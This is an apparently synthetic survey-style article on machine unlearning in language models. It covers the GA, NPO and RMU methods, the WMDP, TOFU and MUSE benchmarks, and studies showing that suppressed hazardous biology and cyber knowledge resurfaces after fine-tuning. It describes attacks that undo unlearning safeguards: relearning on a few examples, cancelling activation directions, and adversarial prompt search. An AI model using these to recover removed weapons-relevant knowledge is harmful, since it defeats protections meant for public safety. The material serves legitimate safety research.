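# Why unlearned knowledge resurfaces after fine-tuning, and how unlearning can be made to last

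## What unlearning does, and what it means for knowledge to return

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen material. The straightforward way to get such a model is to retrain from scratch without that material. For a large language model, this costs far too much to do each time somebody objects to a document, so unlearning methods adjust the finished model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. They use two datasets: the forget set, whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before.

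Developers want unlearning mostly for privacy, copyright and safety. Privacy law in the European Union and California lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, name that right as one origin of the research. On copyright, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point to the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. The safety case concerns knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is a weak safeguard, because adversarial prompts can get round the refusals. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it even when such a prompt succeeds.

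An unlearned model rarely stays as it is. Companies routinely fine-tune models (train them further, on a smaller dataset, for a particular job), and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, observe that unlearning is seldom the last training step in an industrial pipeline. If the developer publishes the weights, anybody can fine-tune the model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, consider this a serious security problem for open-weight models, since a little further training can undo the protection. Wang and colleagues found that the knowledge can also return without an attacker, after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks unrelated to the forget set. This return is called "resurfacing". A developer therefore has to evaluate an unlearning method both right after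 it runs and after the model has been trained on something else.

### The common objective and its variants

Nearly all the methods at issue minimise a sum of two losses. A loss is a number that measures how far the model is from what the trainer wants, and training lowers it by moving the weights in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, the sum is

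L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + γ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is all the model's weights. L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set, L_retain is usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, and γ ≥ 0 sets how much the retain set counts. The methods differ mainly in L_forget. The losses below date from 2024 or earlier, but newer defences still build on them. For example, Xiao and colleagues (May 2026) start from two of them.

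Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest. Ordinary training raises p_θ(y|x), the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the answer y after the prompt x. GA lowers it, by minimising

L_GA(θ) = average over the forget set of log p_θ(y|x)

Gradient ascent (GA) runs training backwards in the hope of undoing it. But its loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues show on a small classifier that an example the model has already unlearned keeps changing the weights as strongly as before. In a language model, this leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, where the output turns to gibberish on every subject. Gradient difference (GradDiff), one of the baselines tested in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), adds the retain loss to GA with γ equal to 1, using ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

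Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the shape of the forget loss itself. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO drops the better answer and casts the forget-set text as the worse one:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β), where r = p_θ(y|x) / p_0(y|x)

In this formula p_0 is the probability under the original model, before unlearning, so r starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. Differentiating the formula shows that each example contributes its GA gradient multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which is 1 at the start and tends to 0 as r does. The positive number β controls how soon this multiplier falls. For example, suppose β is 0.1, a usual setting, and a passage has 40 tokens (the word fragments that the model processes and generates). Once every token has become a little over three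 times less likely, r is about 10⁻²⁰ and the multiplier is about 0.02, so the passage has little further effect on training. In the limit as β goes to 0, the multiplier stays at 1 and NPO becomes GA, as Zhang and colleagues prove. In practice NPO also needs a retain term.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network and does not touch the answer probabilities directly. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, its activations. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the whole loss, retain term included, as

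L_RMU(θ) = average over the forget set of ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over the retain set of ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖²

The vector h_θ(x) holds the activations at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the text x, and h_0(x) holds the same activations in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout; c sets how far along it the target lies. The double bars denote the length of a vector, and α does the job that γ does above. So RMU drags the activations on forget-set text toward one arbitrary point and holds the activations on all other text where they were. Dang and colleagues argue that later layers, fed with this noise, lose confidence in any particular next token, which is why the model answers wrongly or nonsensically. (One version of the paper by Li and colleagues describes a sibling method under the name CUT. Its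 target is a shift computed from the difference between prompts that cast the model as a novice and as an expert.)

### What the benchmarks score

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a benchmark of hazardous knowledge built by Li and colleagues. Its multiple-choice questions have four options each, so guessing scores 25%. One version of the paper lists 4,157 questions; the current set has 3,668, which *TULIP* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Unlearning uses related papers and code, never the questions. When Li and colleagues applied the unlearning method CUT to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

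TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests the privacy case. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data, and experimenters can train a second model on just the other authors with little compute.

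TOFU's score depends on that second model. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with an adjustment for length. They then compare the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the model that never saw the forgotten authors, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. The p-value of this test is TOFU's "forget quality". Above 0.05, the usual threshold, the test finds no significant difference between the two models. The score has no chance level, and *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that it depends heavily on which wording of the right answer the evaluator uses.

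Wang and colleagues instead define "forget quality" as 1 minus accuracy on the WMDP questions. Subtracting their figure from 1 gives forget accuracy, the share of questions about the forgotten material that the model still gets right.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers copyright and privacy together, with BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books as its forget sets. It lists six criteria, two of which concern memory directly. For verbatim memorization, the experimenter gives the model the opening of a passage and measures how closely its continuation overlaps with the real one. For knowledge memorization, the model answers questions about the text, and the same overlap measure compares its answers with the correct ones. The other four cover traces that reveal the text was once in the training data, performance on the retain set, large forget sets, and repeated unlearning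 requests.

MUSE has no fixed chance level either, and zero is the wrong target. On the news articles, the original model scored 58.4 for verbatim memorization and 63.9 for knowledge. A model trained only on the retain set still scored 20.8 and 33.1, because plausible guesses sometimes overlap with the truth. GA and NPO without a retain term scored 0 on both measures, but they also scored 0 on the retain set, which means they had wrecked the model. Overshooting can also defeat the privacy aim, because if a model assigns a text an abnormally low probability, an outsider can infer that someone removed it.

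### Kinds of later fine-tuning

How alarming resurfacing is depends largely on what the later training data contained. Unrelated fine-tuning uses a task that shares no content with the forget set, such as school arithmetic after a model has unlearned biosecurity knowledge. Resurfacing in this case should worry an honest developer most, because developers routinely do this kind of fine-tuning.

Retain-only fine-tuning trains the model on the retain set, the data the developer wanted it to keep, and uses no forgotten examples. It can still bring back forgotten knowledge because the retain set is often close to the forgotten material. Li and colleagues first collected ordinary biology and computing texts as retain sets for WMDP, then found that their method worked better with general Wikipedia text, which was distinct enough "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge".

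Loosely related fine-tuning text is closer still to the unlearned content. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. They use the term "benign relearning" for any recovery from data that leave out the target content, whether those data are unrelated or loosely related to it.

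Direct relearning, the hardest test, trains the model on some of the forgotten data. Wang and colleagues train for one pass over 60 examples from the forget set. If the retraining examples contain the answers to the test questions, the model may simply be learning them from scratch. Xiao and colleagues guard against this by unlearning the whole forget set, retraining on 80% of it, and testing only on the other 20%. They choose the split so that the 80% reveals as little as possible about the 20%. If accuracy on the 20% then jumps, the facts are very unlikely to have come from the new training data.

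### Suppression, removal and the right control

A model that answers badly about the forget set may have lost the information, or it may still hold it in its weights while some change elsewhere keeps it from reaching the output. Xu and colleagues call the second condition behavioral suppression and note that a refusal to answer does not establish that the information has been removed.

Telling the two apart is hard. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of models that had undergone CUT, to see whether the right answers could still be recovered from those activations. The classifiers were only slightly more accurate than chance, so they concluded that CUT does more than hide the information superficially. They also ran an automated search for adversarial prompts against a larger model, Yi-34B. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original model,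 but had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps on the unlearned version. The search covered just two questions, so it is weak evidence, but the more serious problem is that neither test changes the weights. Knowledge that a classifier or a prompt can't recover can still return after a short training run, as the recovery figures for RMU below suggest.

The formal standard requires no assumptions about mechanisms. It compares the unlearned model with a retrained reference, which is trained from scratch with the same procedure but without the forget set. Xu and colleagues define unlearning as exact if the unlearned weights have the same probability distribution as the retrained weights, accounting for the randomness of both procedures. Matching the reference's answers on a finite list of prompts is a much weaker condition.

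In tests of resurfacing, the retrained reference matters most as a control, and it has to go through the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model. Some "forgotten" answers are easy to learn, so a model may learn them anew during fine-tuning. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) gives an example with small networks that classify handwritten digits. Three unlearning methods had cut accuracy on one digit to zero, and re-fitting only the last layer on examples of all ten digits brought it back to between 96.8% and 98.5%. But networks retrained without that digit reached 95.3% after the same re-fit. Almost all of the apparent recovery was therefore new learning, because the features that a network builds for nine digits are nearly good enough for the tenth. Without the control, the result would have looked like proof that the methods had hidden the digit and removed nothing.

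The same experiment did find remaining information about the digit with a different test, which used a single linear map to translate each network's internal features into those of the original network. Accuracy on the digit was then 58.6% for the retrained networks and 84% to 97% for the three unlearning methods. This suggests that some of the information survived unlearning and that the re-fitting test was poor at detecting it.

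For large language models, this control is mostly unavailable. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that full retraining is generally infeasible at that scale and that outsiders have no access to the training data. TOFU and MUSE avoid this problem because their forget sets enter the model through a fine-tuning run that experimenters can repeat. WMDP instead concerns knowledge from the original training, which is scattered over documents that nobody has listed.

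### Why an unrelated step can restore an answer

A short calculation shows how training on one thing can revive another. Let F(θ) be the model's loss on the forgotten answers, which is low when it gives them high probability, and let g_F be the gradient of F. Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on some new dataset D. One step of fine-tuning on D, with step size η, moves the weights from θ to θ − η·g_D. For a small step, the change in F is roughly its gradient times the movement:

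F(θ − η·g_D) ≈ F(θ) − η · (g_F · g_D)

The term in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If it is positive, the step lowers the loss on the forgotten answers and makes them more likely. If it is zero, their likelihood doesn't change, and if it is negative, they become even less likely. The formula doesn't include the subject matter of D, so fine-tuning on arithmetic can bring back forgotten virology if the two happen to pull the shared weights in the same direction.

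The formula also suggests why unlearning is so easily undone. A model that has learned its material well is near a minimum of F, where g_F is close to zero and a small step in any direction changes F little. Unlearning moves the model onto a slope, where any later step that happens to point downhill undoes part of the unlearning. In direct relearning, g_D is close to g_F, so the inner product is close to the squared length of g_F, which cannot be negative. Such a step lowers F in practically any model, including one that never held the knowledge, which is why the control is needed.

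A toy model with two weights illustrates this. The weight a represents access, a general ability to retrieve and output facts, and s represents storage of one particular fact. The model outputs that fact with strength a·s, and the loss on the answer to be forgotten is F = ½(a·s − 1)². Originally a = 1 and s = 1, so F = 0. An unrelated task depends on a but not s, and its loss is ½(a − 1)².

Suppose an unlearning method shuts off access but leaves storage intact, so that a = 0, s = 1, and F rises to 0.5. The gradient of F with respect to (a, s) is then (−1, 0). The gradient of the unrelated loss is also (−1, 0), so the inner product is 1. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that F will drop by 0.1, to 0.4. The exact value, with a at 0.1, is ½ · 0.9² = 0.405. If the unrelated training continues until a is back at 1, F returns to 0, and training on a task that didn't contain the fact has fully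 restored it.

Suppose a second method erases storage and also weakens access, leaving a = 0.5 and s = 0. F is again 0.5, so a test right after unlearning cannot distinguish this model from the first. But here the gradient of F is (0, −0.5) and the gradient of the unrelated loss is (−0.5, 0), so their inner product is zero. The unrelated step moves a to 0.55 and leaves F at exactly 0.5, and the fact stays gone however long that training runs. Direct relearning would still bring it back, because its gradient acts on s.

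Real networks have billions of weights that don't divide so neatly by function, and the formula holds only for one small step. Over many steps, both gradients change, and common optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient, so the relevant quantity is the inner product of g_F with the actual change in the weights. Still, evidence suggests that gradient alignment matters in real networks. Yoon and colleagues compared sets of relearning data and found that the sets that restored more of the forgotten content had gradients more closely aligned with those of that content.

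### Measuring how much came back

Studies start from different models and unlearn to different depths, so raw accuracies are awkward to compare. The recovered share puts them on one scale. It is the rise in forget accuracy after fine-tuning, divided by the drop that unlearning had caused:

recovered share = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

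In the WMDP experiments of Wang and colleagues, the original Zephyr-7B had a forget accuracy of 64%. RMU lowered it to 32%, and direct relearning on 60 examples raised it back to 64%, a recovered share of 32/32, or 100%. NPO lowered accuracy only to 48%, and the same relearning raised it to 63%, a recovered share of 15/16, or about 94%. Xiao and colleagues, using Llama-3.1-8B and the cybersecurity questions, measured 57.6% originally, 28.7% after RMU and 54.6% after relearning, a recovered share of 25.9/28.9, or about 90%. This last share is the most informative of the three because they took the test questions from the part of the forget set that they left out of relearning.

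The ratio doesn't show how much accuracy a method removed. In the first experiment, RMU had removed twice as many points as NPO, but the two shares don't reflect this. When a method has barely lowered accuracy, the denominator is so small that a point or two of noise changes the share greatly. The numerator also counts newly taught answers along with revived ones. Where a retrained reference exists, an experimenter can correct for this by fine-tuning it in the same way and subtracting its gain. For WMDP, the nearest substitute is a set of held-out questions like those of Xiao and colleagues.

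## Arithmetic and news tasks that restore forgotten knowledge in language models

### Ten examples from the retain set

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, brought back most of a model's unlearned biology knowledge with ten training examples. They compared three protected versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU version its developers published, an NPO version they trained themselves, and a version trained to refuse with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of safety training. The original model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and the protected versions scored between 27.9% and 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

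After training on ten examples, the RMU version scored 61.6%, recovering 92% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. The DPO version scored 57.0% (80% recovered) and the NPO version 52.7% (66% recovered). RMU thus held up worse than DPO, the ordinary refusal training, and NPO somewhat better. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 2 points. Training on a thousand examples fully restored all three versions.

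The ten examples came from the retain set, so this was retain-only fine-tuning, although Łucki and colleagues call the examples unrelated. The RMU examples were texts from WMDP's general biology collection, and the NPO and DPO examples were multiple-choice questions, the same format as the test. The experiment therefore doesn't show that arithmetic would have the same effect. It is still strong evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly after fine-tuning, and ten harmless biology texts can't contain 400 answers about dangerous biology.

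Some of their other results involve no training or changes to the weights, so the model cannot have learned the answers in the process. When they cancelled the one direction in each layer's activations along which the RMU model differed from the original, its accuracy rose to 64.7%. Accuracy still reached 54.6% when they computed the directions without the original model. The same method raised the NPO model's accuracy only to 45.1%. They also improved the automated search for adversarial prompts, which Li and colleagues had found ineffective against an unlearned model. The prompts from the improved search raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%.

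### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, design a test that separates revived knowledge from newly taught knowledge. They collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four fifths, and test it on the remaining fifth. Retraining could bring back the held-out facts only if they were still in the weights, because the retraining data does not contain them. This could happen if unlearning had only made the model less likely to give such answers.

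Under their strict definition of removal, the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from the randomness of training, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. High accuracy on the held-out facts shows that the method didn't remove the information, but low accuracy doesn't prove removal, since a better attack might succeed.

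They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Three of their datasets covered knowledge the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP cut from 3,260 questions to 785 so that no question would reveal the answer to another. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. They considered only models whose accuracy on knowledge meant to be kept had fallen by 5% or less.

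On all three datasets, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% by Deeb and Roger's measure. This measure is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It differs from the recovered share because it is well above zero even when no knowledge returns. If the original model scores 65% and the unlearned model 25%, the ratio is already 38% before any recovery. A ratio of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 57%, or a recovered share of about 80%.

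Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. On the dataset of years, RMU was strengthened until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%. This badly damaged the model, but retraining still restored much of its accuracy on the held-out years.

The MMLU result shows knowledge returning across subjects, but it doesn't show specifically that unlearned business knowledge came back after training on chemistry. Deeb and Roger sorted MMLU's subjects into ten categories, retrained on four of them together and tested on a fifth. They report only averages, with no figure for any such pair. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), a summary of the work, Roger confirms that the retraining and test questions "never share the same subject". The four retraining categories had also gone through unlearning, so this was direct relearning, a harsher test than fine-tuning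 on a subject the developer had left alone.

The fourth dataset, invented birthdays, gave different results. Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on random names and birth years, then made it unlearn them. With GradDiff and with wrong-answer training, the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining was less than 35% of the original model's, and therefore below 35%. This dataset also allowed a control, a model that had skipped the first fine-tuning and so had never seen the birthdays. After the same retraining, its accuracy was at most 31.2%. Two of the three methods therefore left the model close to one that had never known the facts. After RMU, retraining still recovered most of the birthdays.

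An earlier version of the paper also reported recovery on this dataset. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find that some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the recovery mostly disappeared once they removed the duplicates. In a correction to the summary, Roger warns that tests on facts added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is, though he notes that his evidence comes from a single dataset. The same warning would apply to MUSE.

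Nobody has settled why the birthdays stayed forgotten. Knowledge from a short fine-tuning run may be shallow and easy to reverse. A reader of Roger's post suggested instead that the model stores random facts separately, so recovering one doesn't help it recover the others. Roger thought this was plausible but noted that the exact years of historical events seem just as isolated, and the model did recover those.

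Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check the test itself. They taught one model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining, which shows that the test can detect hidden knowledge. It could still miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

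Training on one fact might revive another because unlearning suppresses both through the same mechanism. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call such a mechanism an inhibitor in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, and they reproduced the effect in two very small models. In a classifier of points on a plane, they unlearned two groups of points, A and B, together, which cut accuracy on A from 100% to 2%. Relearning B alone raised accuracy on A to 93%. In a one-layer language model with a vocabulary of three letters, unlearning both groups cut accuracy on A from 91% to 33%, and relearning B alone raised it to 76%.

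Qian and colleagues then unlearned A first, while training the model to keep B, and afterwards unlearned both. This should give A its own inhibitor, which relearning B would leave in place. Relearning B now raised A only to 30% in the classifier and 51% in the small language model. The result fits the idea of a shared inhibitor. However, recovery in the classifier also depended on how far the groups overlapped, so some of it may come from ordinary generalisation between nearby points.

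### Six ordinary fine-tuning tasks

The earlier experiments used either a retain set close to the forgotten subject or part of the forget set itself. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a developer fine-tunes an unlearned model for an unrelated task. Their main aim was to evaluate a defence, invariant unlearning, but their undefended models provide the clearest evidence that forgotten knowledge resurfaces after such fine-tuning. They used RMU or NPO to make Zephyr-7B unlearn WMDP's biology material, then fine-tuned separate copies on six public datasets until performance on the new task levelled off.

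The six datasets train the model on tasks unrelated to biology. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. In AGNews, the model sorts news articles into four categories, and in SST-2 it judges whether a film review is favourable. In WinoGrande, it works out what a pronoun refers to. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP, whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

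| Fine-tuning task | RMU: forget accuracy | RMU: recovered share | NPO: forget accuracy | NPO: recovered share | Original model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – | 48% | – | 64% |
| GSM8K | 59% | 84% | 53% | 31% | 63% |
| AGNews | 58% | 81% | 52% | 25% | 64% |
| SST-2 | 58% | 81% | 53% | 31% | 63% |
| WinoGrande | 58% | 81% | 52% | 25% | 63% |
| MNLI | 59% | 84% | 55% | 44% | 63% |
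| QQP | 59% | 84% | 53% | 31% | 63% |
| Average | 58% | 81% | 53% | 31% | 63% |

RMU's forget accuracy rose from 32% to an average of 58%, so the recovered share is (58 − 32) / (64 − 32) = 26/32, or 81%. For NPO it is (53 − 48) / (64 − 48) = 5/16, or 31%. Because the published scores have only two decimal places, NPO's share could be anywhere from 25% to 38%, and RMU's from 78% to 84%. NPO's range is wider because it had removed less knowledge.

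Each accuracy after fine-tuning is an average of three measurements, taken a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and at the end. An average of 58% could mean a steady 58%, or a rise from 52% to 59% to 63%. Wang and colleagues describe RMU's forgetting as wearing off quickly while performance on the new task improves, so the finished model, which a company would release, has probably recovered more knowledge than the table suggests.

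RMU's accuracy varied by only one point between fine-tuning on arithmetic, film reviews and pronouns, which suggests that almost any further training of this length would undo its forgetting. The developer would not notice anything wrong, because the RMU models did the new tasks about as well as the fine-tuned original, averaging 82.4% against 82.5%.

Fine-tuning also changed the models' free text. Given a passage about the herpes virus, the NPO model had produced a string of slashes and asterisks before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it continued the passage in fluent medical prose about how the virus becomes latent in nerve tissue. This is textbook material, so unlearning had evidently disabled harmless as well as dangerous knowledge of virology.

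NPO held up better on a different base model. When Wang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, forget accuracy fell from 72% to 27%, much further than on Zephyr. Fine-tuning on the six tasks raised it only to 39% on average, restoring about 27% of the lost accuracy.

### News articles and novels

Wang and colleagues also tested NPO on MUSE. On the BBC articles, NPO cut the verbatim memorization score from 58.40 to 2.53. Fine-tuning the model on WinoGrande, a pronoun-resolution task, then raised the score to 57.27, which reversed 98% of the drop.

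WinoGrande was the extreme case, as the scores for the other tasks show.

| Fine-tuning task (NPO on BBC news) | Verbatim score, forget set | Knowledge score, forget set | Knowledge score, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.40 | 63.90 | 55.20 |
| NPO, no fine-tuning | 2.53 | 40.76 | 36.25 |
| SST-2 | 3.63 | 44.12 | 38.83 |
| AGNews | 13.96 | 53.87 | 44.43 |
| MNLI | 32.54 | 48.61 | 46.54 |
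| QQP | 33.46 | 54.21 | 45.86 |
| GSM8K | 35.38 | 52.73 | 47.29 |
| WinoGrande | 57.27 | 64.96 | 54.36 |

The average verbatim score after fine-tuning is 29.4, a recovered share of 48%. Some of that rise may be guesswork, since a model that was trained only on the retain set and never saw the articles scored 20.8 in the original MUSE experiments. NPO's 2.53 was therefore far too low, and the scores after fine-tuning on SST-2 and AGNews are still below 20.8. The other four tasks raised the score well above that level. AGNews consists of news stories, yet it restored less verbatim text than arithmetic did, so closeness of subject doesn't explain the differences.

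A better clue is in the retain column, which measures the model's knowledge of articles it was supposed to keep. NPO had lowered this score from 55.20 to 36.25, and fine-tuning raised it again. The tasks that raised it most also restored the most forgotten text. WinoGrande ranks first on both measures, GSM8K second, AGNews fifth and SST-2 last. With six tasks this is only suggestive, but it would be expected if NPO had impaired a general ability to recall news text, and any training that revived this ability brought back wanted and unwanted articles together.

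*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a similar case with a different unlearning method. The unlearned model had become worse at answering general questions, so the researchers fine-tuned it on a broad set of instructions to restore that ability. Its MMLU accuracy recovered, but so did its knowledge of the forgotten BBC articles, even though the instruction data was unlikely to overlap with them.

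Fine-tuning restored only part of what the model had forgotten about the Harry Potter books. NPO had reduced the score for verbatim text from 99.80 to zero and the score for knowledge from 59.40 to zero. After fine-tuning, the verbatim score stayed below 10 on every task, while the knowledge score rose to between 31.58 and 38.03. The model could again answer many questions about the stories but still could not recite them. Some of those answers may be good guesses, as with the news articles.

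### Why RMU forgets more and then loses more

On Zephyr, RMU began 16 points below NPO and finished 5 points above it. The experiment by Łucki and colleagues suggests that RMU's lower start was not the only reason it recovered more. Their RMU and NPO versions started at almost the same accuracy, 29.9% and 29.5%, but RMU recovered 92% of its lost accuracy, while NPO recovered 66%. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a 2026 retest on Llama-3-8B, also started the two methods at similar accuracy and found that arithmetic training raised RMU from 28.1% to 69.5% but NPO only from 26.8% to 49.3%.

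The way RMU works offers a better explanation. It scrambles the activations at one layer, which greatly lowers accuracy with little harm to anything else. But the later layers still hold whatever knowledge they held before, and they can use it again if further training weakens the response that produces the noise. In the published RMU model, unlearning had changed only three early layers. Łucki and colleagues brought accuracy back to 56.7% just by cancelling the noise direction in the last of those three.

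NPO's effects are more spread out than RMU's. Łucki and colleagues traced the loss of biology knowledge to 2.0% of the weights for NPO and 0.9% for RMU, and cancelling directions restored much less of the knowledge after NPO. They see "signs of deep unlearning" in this. But their NPO model had also lost 6 points on MMLU, compared with 1 point for RMU, so some of what stayed lost may be general damage. In tests by Wang and colleagues, direct relearning also restored almost everything that NPO had removed, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

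With both methods, facts may also resurface because the unlearning isn't selective enough. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* reports that when a model unlearns that Paris is the capital of France, it also unlearns that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. If a method works partly by suppressing knowledge that such facts share, later training that needs this knowledge will restore it, along with the forgotten fact.

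Measurements inside two other models are consistent with this explanation. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) restored selected parts of models that had been unlearned with GradDiff or DPO. Restoring the weights that store facts recovered almost nothing, because unlearning had barely changed them. Most of the original behaviour returned when the researchers restored the signals that control how strongly the last few layers draw on those weights.

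### What the results leave open without a retrained reference

The six-task experiment lacks its most important control, a version of Zephyr trained without WMDP's biology, because nobody has one. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the same tasks, and its biology accuracy stayed at 63% or 64%, so it is very unlikely that the tasks taught any biology. But fine-tuning might still raise the score of a model that had never learned the material, by making it better at eliminating wrong options or at using general biology to guess.

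The missing score could change how the results look. Suppose a retrained reference would get 40% after the same fine-tuning. RMU's 32% before fine-tuning would then have been too low, and 8 points of its 26-point rise would only have brought it level with the reference. The other 18 points would still cover three quarters of the gap between the reference and the original model. NPO would look worse than its small recovered share implies, because it would have kept a third of the forbidden knowledge at 48%, before any fine-tuning, and would have had more than half at 53%, after it.

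According to the Llama-3-8B retest, multiple-choice scores can also overstate how much usable knowledge has returned, because a model can pick the right letter without being able to explain the answer. Deeb and Roger's held-out design doesn't rule this out, but it does make it very hard to argue that retraining taught the model the answers.

These gaps affect the estimates of how much knowledge came back far more than they affect the conclusion that a good deal of it had survived. They also limit any claim that a method has succeeded. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main families of methods in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found none that matched a model retrained without the forget set. They think TOFU, WMDP and MUSE measure suppression well but can't certify removal. Retraining a model for comparison is practical with small image classifiers, and forgotten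 examples come back in those too after fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

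## Forgotten author names: whether shared topic or shared sentence form brings knowledge back

Training a model on arithmetic, film reviews or pronouns can bring back forgotten biology knowledge, so the new data need not share a subject with the knowledge it restores. Some researchers still think topic matters most, and that text closer to the forgotten material restores more of it. Others think sentence form matters more, and the best evidence for this view comes from TOFU's invented authors.

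### Loosely related text

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that a shared topic can bring knowledge back. The researchers trained Llama-2-7b-chat to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then unlearned it. Next, they trained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4 and containing no text from the excerpt. They tested the model by giving it the first half of each of 15 short passages and measuring how much its continuation overlapped with the real text. Unlearning had greatly reduced this overlap, but it rose again after the training on general facts, most clearly when the unlearning method was GA or NPO.

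Fine-tuning on general background text also restored hazardous knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained unlearned copies of Zephyr-7B on general paragraphs from public articles, then had another language model grade their answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.92. GA lowered the score to 1.67, and training on the paragraphs raised it to 5.2. NPO lowered it to 1, and the same training raised it to 5.08. In both cases, the model regained 83% of the points it had lost.

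They attribute this to associations between pieces of text that unlearning leaves intact. To test this explanation, they taught a model strings of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", unlearned the strings, and retrained the model on each string only as far as "Anthony". The retraining data never included "Mark". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original strings, the retrained model produced it in every test. It did so in 23% of tests when the pair had occurred three times, and in none when it had occurred once.

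Hu and colleagues also varied the retraining text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in 100% of tests, English women's names in 20%, and gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" in 9% each. They conclude that related text works better. But the results fit an explanation based on form at least as well as one based on topic, because the women's names, which resemble the forgotten strings in form but don't include "Anthony", worked better than the Japanese text that does.

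In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) compared training sets of high, middle and low relevance on three unlearning tasks. None of the sets contained the answers to the test questions. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, the high set described the character, the middle set covered wizards and magic in general, and the low set was Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. The score, from 0 to 1, is the overlap between a model's answers and those it gave before unlearning.

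| Forgotten material (unlearned with NPO) | No further training | High relevance | Middle relevance | Filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter trivia | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
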